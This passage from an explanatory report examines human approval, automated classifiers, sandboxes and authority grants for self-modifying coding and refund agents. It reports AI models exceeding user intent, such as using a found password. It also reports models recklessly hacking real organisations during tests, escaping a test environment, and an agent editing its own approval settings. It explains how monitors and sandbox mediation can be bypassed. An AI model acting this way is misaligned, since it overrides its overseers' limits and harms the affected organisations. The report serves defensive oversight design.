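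Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that diffs may help because they give people something concrete to check.

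These findings come from developers' reports of their own habits, and quickly approving a familiar, harmless command is not a mistake. The survey shows where people look less closely, but not how many dangerous commands they approve. Measuring that requires knowing in advance which commands are dangerous.

### Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment Anthropic ran before making auto mode the default, to test whether people would approve a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text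 of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
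| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table lets us estimate how much human review adds to the automated check. If a company lets auto mode block what it can and has a person review the rest, 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands reach that person, who stops 6 of them. This raises the number stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). If the testers had been as good at spotting these 116 commands as they were overall, they would have stopped about 16. Commands that got past the automated check were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so human review after the check adds less protection than we would expect from the two separate rates.

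When the person reviews commands first and auto mode second, the two checks stop the same 943 commands, but auto mode stops most of them. It blocked 800 (88%) of the 910 dangerous commands that people had approved.

The estimate of what a person adds after auto mode assumes that this person behaves like the testers, who had to answer every prompt. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. Auto mode's rate stayed level. A person who saw only the few prompts that an automated check passed on might stay more alert, or might relax because the check had already screened the commands. Even at 17%, that person would stop about 20 of the 116 commands and bring the total to 91%.

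In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which is more informative. Plans come up less often, describe in ordinary words something the user has just requested, and invite corrections. Some of the rejections must be matters of taste, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance, but they do show that users are willing to refuse when they can judge what they are being asked to approve.

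Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% of these rules allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

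The experiment has clear limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to justify a change in the product. The testers were not working in their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and did not know the code well. Someone responsible for a company's live database might look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas a project's owner has the greatest advantage over an outsider in spotting commands that are dangerous only in that project, like the build command that deletes source code. These limits do not easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but the 13.6% figure may not hold for people doing their usual work.

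Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This result agrees with the experiment's, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own modes and tasks, and flagged sessions are not typical.

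### What the automated check gets wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports the errors made by the classifier that checks the agent's actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A fast first stage, which leans towards blocking, approves or flags each action. A slower second stage reasons about the actions the first one flags.

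The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40 actions. A wrongly blocked action usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

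The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had understood the task but gone further than its user wanted, for example by using a password it happened to find. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these and the full check missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

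The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had noticed at least some of the dangers at the prompt. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every action carefully. This is consistent with the later experiment. The check does better than people who click through prompts. A careful reader may do better still, but few people stay careful for fifty prompts. Even after that experiment, Anthropic recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

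In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a forced push, which overwrites the history of a branch. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. According to the current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch, and the permission normally covers one action.

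The shop would have the same problem if a check counted approval of one goodwill refund for a dented box as approval of the next twenty. If the agent remembers months of conversations, there are also many more old approvals that the check could misapply in this way.

### Whether code reviewers tire too

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents over about seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in people's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

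Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so general leniency does not explain the rise for agent-written ones. Better code might explain it, since the agents received updates during 2025 and Yu and colleagues did not separately measure the quality of the agents' code. They think the fall in comments points to less effort by reviewers, but better code would also attract fewer comments.

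A follow-up study of the same reviewers gives some reason to doubt that they were tiring. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined the wording of about 10,000 comments and found no steady decline in the range of vocabulary, the amount of technical detail or the share of comments that called for some action. If the reviewers were tiring, it showed mainly in how often they commented, since the comments they did write were about as specific as before.

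Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. Over 50% of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. Both findings can be true, because Agarwal and colleagues counted whether anybody looked at a change, while Yu and colleagues followed what regular reviewers did when they looked.

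Who reviews the code also matters. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code appears better reviewed than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and worse reviewed if not. GitHub's rule on required approvals excludes that developer.

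### The dispute over ending human code review

If reviewers approve more and comment less, one response is to stop requiring human review, as Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review*. Teams review code to find defects, keep a common style, spread knowledge and stay aware of changes, and he thinks agents can now serve each of these purposes more cheaply and on every change. He considers it a dead end to have people review code that agents write, because agents produce plausible code faster than anyone can read it. The queue grows, and reviewers approve code because it looks right and passes the tests, so their approval gives only the appearance of assurance.

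In his proposal, a separate agent reviews each change, and people step in when that agent is uncertain or the change is high-risk. He would also have people review new architecture and regulated code, where a named person must answer for the result. He accepts that a reviewing model may silently miss a defect, and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree. He answers the objection that only people can judge whether a change suits the long-term design by saying that line-by-line review rarely considers this.

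Monperrus presents no new data, and part of his case rests on how well agents repair known bugs. Reviewing is a different task, because the reviewer first has to notice that something is wrong. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) measures this more directly, using tests based on human reviewers' remarks on 184 pull requests. An AI tool reviews each pull request, a coding agent revises the code in response, and the tool's score is the share of tests that the revised code passes. The tools scored between about a quarter and a third. Because the tests are based on human remarks, human reviewers score 100% by construction, and a tool gets no credit for finding problems they missed. The benchmark dates from March 2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

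Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, replies to Monperrus as a programmer who already runs the kind of system Monperrus recommends, with separate agents checking correctness, conventions and security. He agrees that people should stop searching diffs for defects, but objects that agents check code against a request and cannot judge whether the request was right. Somebody has to decide what the software should do and answer for the result. Monperrus treats this as an exception, while Crosley finds that it comes up with every important change. In the shop's case, an AI reviewer might well notice that an empty delivery date counts as late, but it cannot decide whether the shop should believe the carrier when the customer disagrees.

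The rejection rate for plans gives Crosley some support, since a plan involves the user's intentions most directly. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, goes further and calls review the most valuable skill in software, because the hard part is now deciding whether to trust what an agent has written. He adds that a lone developer without users and a team with a ten-year-old application need very different kinds of review.

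Agarwal and colleagues looked for patterns in 3,100 articles and online discussions by people who work with code. These people disagree on whether fully automatic review makes code better or worse. Many also say that when nobody has read the code closely, nobody understands it well or feels responsible for it, and the next review becomes harder. Counting defects would not capture these problems. These are opinions, which Agarwal and colleagues offer as claims to test.

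Monperrus has better evidence for the problem than for his solution. People do approve too easily, although the clearest proof of this is about commands and he writes about code. There is much less evidence that agents can take over all of the reviewing, and his own exceptions leave much of it to people. The dispute is therefore about which changes need a person to review them. This is hard to decide for a system like the refund assistant, because its riskiest changes can look routine. For example, most reviewers, human or AI, would not consider a note saying that the shop refunds postage on dented boxes to be a high-risk change.

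### An operator who could not read the code

Some people have never been able to review code carefully. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice whose software handles scheduling and payroll and helps with note-taking. Coding agents wrote it for an operator who had no formal training in software and could not have built it alone. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

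The operator described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. After the agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran and a second agent, which had not seen the first agent's conversation, reviewed the change. The change then went to staging, a private copy of the system where she could try it. Nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval, and the agents had no access to live data.

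At the end of a session, an agent could also propose a lesson for later work, but the project stored it only if she approved. Her agents reread the project's rulebook and saved skills at the start of every session, so her approvals determined how they would behave in future. The refund assistant saves its notes and skills without an approval step.

This arrangement worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended, but badly for things she could learn only from other software. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so a check that never ran did not lower the score. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure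 and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work.

The operator learned to check that her tests worked. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. When a test was meant to catch a certain failure, the project recreated that failure on purpose to see whether the test detected it. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four outside sources: three lists of common security weaknesses and the US rules on protecting health data. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%, although this does not establish that the platform is secure.

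One case cannot show that the operator's method leads to fewer defects than another. She also helped create the process under study, and the reviewing agents were from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors. The failures are still informative because they happened in a project whose operator took approval seriously. She could refuse any change, but her decisions about backups and audits depended on the accuracy of the reports she received.

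### Why edits inside a project need no prompt

In auto mode, Claude Code lets an agent edit most files inside the project folder without asking the user or the classifier. Anthropic's reason is that people can review these edits through version control, which records every version of the code and can restore an earlier one. This is a good reason in a reviewed coding environment, because an edit in the project folder is a draft, and customers keep using the version on the server. If the agent tries to run what it has just written, the classifier usually checks the command.

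The reason holds only if nothing important depends on the edit before someone reads it. The refund assistant does not meet this condition, even if the shop keeps the assistant's notes and skills under version control, because the assistant has already been using the skill for late parcels to pay refunds all week by the time the accountant opens the diff.

Anthropic lists certain paths as protected in Claude Code, including the version control folder and the folder holding the agent's own configuration. Anthropic says writes to these paths never go through automatically, except in sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions. In auto mode, they go to the classifier even if a standing rule would allow them. Such files are a small exception in a coding project, but the refund assistant's notes, skills and instructions all shape what it does next, so the same precaution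 would have to cover nearly everything it can edit.

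## What a sandbox limits and what it leaves open

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems running code can reach. An approver has to predict what a command will do, but a sandbox's limits apply whatever the command does. Suppose the shop runs the assistant's routine for late parcels in a sandbox where it can read the order records, connect to the carrier's tracking site and send requests to the payment tool. If a mistake makes the routine try to open the staff payroll file, the operating system blocks the attempt, even though nobody has reviewed the routine.

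### Files, networks and credentials

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for the commands its agent runs, though users have to turn it on. According to Anthropic's documentation, the operating system enforces the limits, which also cover any program that a command starts. By default, commands can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but users can add others. Commands can read nearly everything on the computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks those files.

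A sandboxed command has no direct connection to the internet. Its requests go to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes them on only if the destination is on a list of allowed sites, which starts empty.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. If the network is open, code that reads a secret key can send it to a stranger. If code can write anywhere, it can edit a file that the computer runs at start-up and gain network access that way.

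Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, need separate protection. If the routine's password for the tracking site is in the sandbox, any code there can copy it. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead, and the proxy swaps in the real password only on requests to sites the user has named. In the web version of Claude Code, the credential for uploading code also stays outside the sandbox. A proxy attaches it after checking, among other things, that the upload goes to the right branch.

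Like Claude Code's permission system, the sandbox protects certain files even in folders where commands can write, including the program's settings, its skills and the scripts it runs automatically. A command that could edit these files could give itself new permissions or leave code that later runs outside the sandbox. Users cannot remove this protection from a single file without turning off file isolation altogether.

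However, this sandbox covers only commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow the permission rules, so blocking a folder in the sandbox does not stop the file-reading tool from opening files there. If a supplier tells the shop that its assistant "runs in a sandbox", the shop should ask which parts of the assistant the sandbox covers.

### Containers and virtual machines

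An operator can enclose the whole agent by running it in a container or a virtual machine. A container separates a program from others on the computer, but all the containers share one kernel, the core of the operating system. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* puts that kernel at about 40 million lines of code and treats every request a program makes to it as a possible route for an attack. A flaw in how the kernel handles network traffic, for example, affects every container on the machine. The kernel is also far larger than what Anderson thought people could analyse and test completely.

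A virtual machine has its own kernel and connects to the real computer through only a few simple interfaces. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through one of those interfaces. Virtual machines used to be slow to start, but lightweight versions called microVMs now make it practical to give each agent its own. *Sandboxing Coding Agents* (Holloran, 2026) suggests a locked-down container or an operating-system sandbox while someone is watching the agent, and a microVM when nobody is.

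A University of Cambridge guide for the university's engineers points out that their computers often hold keys to live systems, and that the damage a misled agent can do depends on what it can reach. This is true even in a virtual machine. If the shop stores a password for its live database there, the agent can delete the database without escaping the virtual machine.

### Permitted actions can still be wrong

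If it works as intended, a sandbox determines which systems code can touch. It does not determine whether the code uses them correctly.

| What the late-parcel routine does | Does the sandbox stop it? |
|---|---|
| Opens the staff payroll file | Yes, if the shop has blocked that file |
| Sends customers' addresses to an unknown website | Yes, because the site is not on the list |
| Sends the same addresses to the carrier's website | No, because the carrier is on the list |
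| Overwrites good order notes with bad ones | No, if it has permission to update the notes |
| Refunds postage on a parcel that left an hour ago | No, because it has access to the payment tool |

The payment tool's daily limit still caps total refunds, but the sandbox adds no further limit. A sandbox also would not have stopped the customer's remark about dented boxes from becoming a shop policy, because the assistant used only files and tools it was supposed to use.

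Data can also leave through allowed sites. In Holloran's example, an agent that can read a secret and access GitHub could post the secret on a public page there. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the site's name but does not inspect encrypted traffic. Even the strictest sandbox usually leaves a connection to the language model's provider open, because the model runs on the provider's computers. Anthropic notes that whatever Claude Code reads goes to the model's provider, with or without a sandbox.

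### How sandboxes and approval divide the work

OpenAI describes the sandbox for Codex as the technical boundary, and the approval policy as the rule for when the agent must ask for approval, for instance before acting outside that boundary. In Auto-review mode, a second AI agent answers these requests instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only the reviewer. The sandbox's limits stay the same, and nobody reviews actions that it already allows.

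In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. They call it illustrative and warn that the proportions depend on the task, the environment and the sandbox setup.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| The action stayed inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| The agent asked to leave the sandbox and the reviewer approved | 713 |
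| The reviewer refused and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer refused and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of 3. The reviewer approved 99% of requests, which suggests that most of what the sandbox blocks is harmless. Trębacz and colleagues give ordinary network requests and simple scripts as typical examples.

The snapshot does not show whether the 713 approvals were correct. In a test with invented cases, where an agent did more than its user wanted, the reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions it should have refused. If real cases were similar, and all seven refusals in the snapshot were justified, the reviewer would have missed about one dangerous action among the 713 it approved. This estimate is rough because the test cases were not real. People testing the system also found ways to mislead the reviewer,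 and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of check ever to give firm guarantees.

There is no similar estimate for the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, because the reviewer never saw them. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model with hidden intentions could do harm there unnoticed, and recommend other kinds of monitoring for this risk. Honest mistakes inside the sandbox go unreviewed too. If the refund assistant's skills were in a folder it could write to, saving a new skill would also go unreviewed. The shop would have to protect the folder, as Claude Code does, before a new skill could trigger a request for approval.

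An existing approval can also let a command run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, normally with approval from the user or a classifier. But if the user has already written a rule allowing that command, the rule also approves the retry, so no prompt appears. Someone who wrote the rule to avoid interruptions may not realise this. Users can switch off these retries.

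### Trying out a change and running it

A system that changes itself needs a sandbox for two purposes. A trial sandbox is for testing a proposed change without real customers or money. A live sandbox surrounds the working system and limits the damage from changes that turn out badly. The trial sandbox can be very strict because no customer is waiting for an answer, but the live one has to let real refunds through.

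Suppose the shop tests the late-parcel routine on 500 of last year's orders, replacing the payment tool with a stand-in that records requests and pays nothing, and the routine gets every order right. It could still fail in live use for several reasons.

The sandbox data may differ from live data. Nearly all of last year's parcels now have a delivery date, so the trial may never include an order with an empty date. The routine's error with empty dates would then go unnoticed until live use.

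Permissions may also differ between the trial and live use. If the sandbox has no internet access, the routine cannot reach the carrier's site and may fall back on the date in the shop's records, in which case the trial tests only the fallback. The code that reads the carrier's page then runs for the first time in live use, with real money at stake.

Live use also lasts longer than a trial. The trial may take ten minutes, while the routine may run for a year. In that time, the carrier may redesign its page, and the assistant may add notes and other skills that affect how it uses the routine. The trial shows only how the change worked with the system as it was that day.

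The shop can make the trial more realistic by adding current orders, real connections and more time, but each addition gives an untested change more chances to do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls for wider discussion of this trade-off, because internet access makes safety tests both more realistic and more dangerous.

Once a change is promoted out of the trial sandbox, the trial's limits no longer apply to it. A routine that could only send requests to a stand-in payment service can now move real money, so the live sandbox has to set its own limits.

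Promotion can also happen by accident. Anthropic's sandbox runtime encloses all of Claude Code, but Anthropic warns that a session may still be able to write to files from which Claude Code loads its settings. Anything harmful in those files can run outside the sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code. The runtime automatically blocks the riskiest of these files, but on Linux it lists them when the session starts, so the list doesn't cover project folders that the session creates later. Anthropic therefore advises users to check what an unattended session has written. For the refund assistant, this check would have to come before the next conversation, when the assistant loads its new notes and skills.

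### When the sandbox is not as described

A specification such as "This environment has no internet access" can be false. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which Anthropic's models entered the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An outside partner had built all four tests.

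Neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about the open connection. In July, after OpenAI reported an escape by its own models, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. It could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

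The false description also affected how the models behaved, because a model that believes it has no internet access has a reason to think any company it can reach is part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic considered this a large part of the explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had changed its view and concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. One model recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped once it realised its target was real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran that part of the test.

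The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem with a supplier, not as four separate failures by models. This fairly describes how the connection came to be open, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But it doesn't explain why models continued after seeing signs that their targets were real. The shop could have both problems if it told its assistant that the payment tool was only a test copy when someone had connected the real one.

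Two other incidents from 2026 involved different weaknesses. OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Checking the settings would have revealed Anthropic's open connection, but not this flaw. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers deliberately gave an Anthropic model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. The sandbox allowed what the testers had intended, so only a limit on the model's actions, or someone watching, could have helped.

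Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the sandbox's configuration. The company now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. It also asks for limits to be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. The instruction still applies if the model turns out to have internet access, but a claim that it has none would then be misleading.

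Monitoring can fail because of the same false claim. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the incident that Anthropic considers most worrying because it relied on that reasoning and wrongly classed the environment as simulated. A monitor therefore needs evidence of what the agent can reach that is independent of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours.

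The incidents also make trial results harder to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated version of the most worrying case and found that the model involved took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems.

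Users may think a sandbox is protecting them when it isn't running. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, though users can set it to refuse to start instead. Users can test the sandbox by asking the agent to do something the sandbox should block, such as creating a file in a forbidden folder. They have to ask the agent rather than type the command themselves, because commands that users type usually run outside the sandbox. If an agent changes its own tools, users need to repeat the test, because a new tool may run outside the sandbox even if the old ones ran inside it.

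### Whether people switch it off

Tight isolation can stop an agent from doing its job, and frustrated users may remove it. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users, tired of restrictions, switch to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, while others write rules that let large classes of commands run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's documentation lists many everyday tools that fail inside its sandbox, including Docker, a program for running containers, and most software for connecting to databases. The usual remedy is to run the tool outside the sandbox, with all of the user's access.

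But a sandbox can also make an agent easier to use, because actions inside it need no approval. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. At OpenAI, by April 2026, most use of the Codex desktop app (measured by the amount of text processed) was in Auto-review mode, which keeps the sandbox. Both companies were describing their own staff and products, and neither figure measures how often the sandbox interfered with the work. Still, people who could have chosen fewer restrictions kept some, at least when they had a convenient alternative to frequent prompts.

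How much isolation restricts an agent's work also depends on the job. A coding agent may need a new software package or an unfamiliar website at any moment. The refund assistant can do nearly all its work with the order records, the payment tool, a few carriers' sites and its model provider, so the objection is much weaker for the shop than for a programmer.

The list of allowed sites will still need additions, for example when the shop starts using a new carrier. Claude Code can make temporary additions in auto mode. The agent names the sites a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and approval opens those sites for that command only. This avoids the usual problem of people adding exceptions in a hurry and never removing them.

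As with other controls, a self-modifying agent must not be able to change its sandbox's settings. Claude Code lets administrators set the rules centrally and override any looser settings in a project's files, which are the files an agent is most likely to edit.

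## Whether an approval survives a change in what was approved

Suppose the shop had introduced its refund assistant in stages. In March the manager approved a version that could read order records, draft refunds for an employee to pay, and send replies to customers. In June an engineer connected the assistant to the payment tool, so it could pay refunds itself. By October the assistant had saved several hundred notes, including the one about dented boxes. Nobody has withdrawn the March approval, and the assistant still works under it.

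A grant is the authority an approval gives, including its scope and duration. People often issue long-lasting grants without realising it. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) points out that installing a skill for an agent creates a standing authorisation, whereas a prompt covers only a single request. The manager's March approval was also a standing authorisation, so the shop has to decide whether it covers the assistant as it is in October.

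### Ceiling, active authority and envelope

Zhang and Zhang divide this decision into three questions. Did the agent or its task change in a way that matters to this grant? If the grant is still valid, how much authority should be active now? What is the most authority the agent can ever have, whatever happens during operation?

In their model, a grant fixes three things when someone issues it. The effect ceiling, written $B$, is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under the grant. The initial active authority, $P_0$, is the part of the ceiling the agent can use from the start. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change the grant may survive. A monitor outside the agent's control stores the grant and checks each protected action against it.

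The ceiling of the March grant contains reading orders, drafting refunds and sending replies. When the payment tool arrives, the harness proposes a larger active authority that also includes paying refunds. The monitor then calculates the authority actually in force at time $t$:

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

The intersection $\cap$ contains only what is in both sets. Paying refunds is not in $B$, so the intersection excludes it, and the assistant cannot pay anybody until the manager issues a new grant.

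Suppose she issues a grant in October. Its ceiling includes postage refunds and refunds of whole orders up to $50, but at first only postage refunds are active. (In the model, the daily limit of $1,000 is a budget, separate from the set of permitted effects.) The assistant can give up authority at any time. To gain authority within the ceiling, or to exchange one permission for another, it has to meet a condition written into the grant, such as passing a test.

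The October envelope is meant to ensure that the assistant is still the one the manager approved. It might allow new notes about carriers but not a switch of model provider. If the harness switches provider, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is a $4 postage refund. If the assistant instead asks for authority to pay $200 refunds, which exceeds the ceiling on what it can do, the monitor withholds only the authority above the ceiling, and the grant continues.

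The envelope has to stay fixed for as long as the grant lasts. If it shrank whenever the assistant gave up some authority, a change permitted in October could become a violation in November, and the assistant would lose its grant for becoming more cautious.

### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain premises, no change to an agent can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings that users have issued. They call this non-amplification. Take any action $a$ that the monitor admits when the agent is in state $S_t$. Let $\mathrm{Req}(a)$ be the effects that the action requests, as verified by the monitor, and $\mathrm{Eff}(S_t,a)$ the effects it really has. Then

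$$\mathrm{Eff}(S_t,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

where $\subseteq$ means "is contained in". The first step is a premise, that requests truly bound effects. The second is the monitor's rule for admitting actions, and the third follows from the intersection with $B$. If every protected effect has to pass the monitor, the chain covers all of them. The proof never mentions how the agent changed or how many times, so it applies even to changes that nobody foresaw.

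The proof is short because its premises are strong. One of them is complete mediation, the rule that the check runs at every access. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes how self-modification can break this rule. An agent that can run code writes a function that sends email directly, bypassing the email tool that the monitor watches. The paper treats complete interception as an assumption about how an organisation has built its system, and leaves open whether anyone can guarantee it for agents that modify themselves. For the shop, the premise holds only if the assistant has no way to move money except through the payment tool.

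The premise about requests is harder to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which only this premise fails. A coding agent has a grant to edit files and run tests, with no network access. Its harness then loads a new network service without notifying the monitor. The agent runs the tests with a setting that sends their output to the new server. The monitor receives a request to run tests and correctly admits it based on the information it has. The data still leaves, and the agent can repeat this any number of times.

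A monitor cannot calculate everything an agent could do if the agent may run arbitrary commands. That is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in general. The monitor therefore has to overestimate what the agent could do, and will sometimes suspend one that would have done no harm. A request to a narrow tool, such as refunding $20 on a certain order, has much more predictable effects than a request to run a script, which could do almost anything.

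An agent that delegates work must not give its helper more authority than it has itself. If the assistant starts a second agent to trace lost parcels, that agent may receive only the authority the subtask needs. Each action must also be valid under a single grant, so an agent cannot combine two narrow grants to justify something that neither allows. These rules check each helper against the agent that started it, but they do not add up what several helpers spend. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of authority across a whole population of agents.

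Finally, the agent must not be able to change the monitor or the monitor's stored grants and log. OpenClaw once failed to meet this condition because its list of protected settings was out of date, which allowed an agent to edit its own approval settings.

Even when every premise holds, the theorem does not show that a permitted action serves the user, a limit it shares with any reference monitor. Zhang and Zhang include a separate check on whether an action fits the user's goal, but the proof does not rely on it because that check requires judgement about meaning. The theorem also does not cover how information flows between permitted actions. It becomes less useful as the ceiling gets looser, and a grant without limits satisfies it trivially. The paper gives no general method for choosing a ceiling and does not measure how often real agents outgrow their grants.

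### Six classes of change

To apply the envelope, a monitor needs a list of changes to look for. Zhang and Zhang give six classes, shown here with examples from the shop.

| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The assistant saves a new skill, or the harness switches model provider | Examine the agent again, and continue only if the envelope allows this kind of change |
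| Capability | An engineer connects a tool that issues store credit | Recalculate the active authority, then reduce it or request a new grant |
| Delegation | The assistant starts another agent to trace lost parcels | Give that agent only what the subtask needs |
| Task or phase | The assistant moves from drafting refunds to paying them | Require an explicit step before the new phase begins |
| Trust context | A customer's remark becomes a saved rule | Record where the rule came from, and review it before it affects anything important |
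| Enforcement | Someone loosens the sandbox or switches off the log | Stop, and allow such changes only from outside the agent |

The classes overlap. The rule about dented boxes, for instance, changed both the control state and the trust context. A change in one of these classes does not automatically end a grant. A note about a slow tracking page changes the control state, but the manager can decide in advance that the grant will survive such notes.

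A change of phase is the easiest to miss. In Zhang and Zhang's example, a coding agent finishes its tests and begins to upload its work to a shared repository. Its model, memory and tools are unchanged, but its next action affects other people. The same could happen at the shop if the assistant had both the drafting tool and the payment tool from the first day. The manager might approve it after watching it draft refunds for a month, and a check for altered files would find no change when it began to pay them. A grant therefore has to specify the task as well as the agent.

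A new model may need exactly the same permissions as the old one and still fall outside the approval, because the manager approved an agent that ran on a particular provider's model.

Checking changes one at a time can miss what they do in combination, a weakness Zhang and Zhang call compositional drift. The envelope may allow an agent to add a software package and to edit a configuration file. Each change is harmless alone, but together they may open a connection to the internet. Zhang and Zhang consider this the main unsolved problem in their model. Until someone solves it, the list of permitted changes can serve as a quick first filter, but the monitor also has to check what the resulting system can do.

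### Why a good record cannot raise the ceiling

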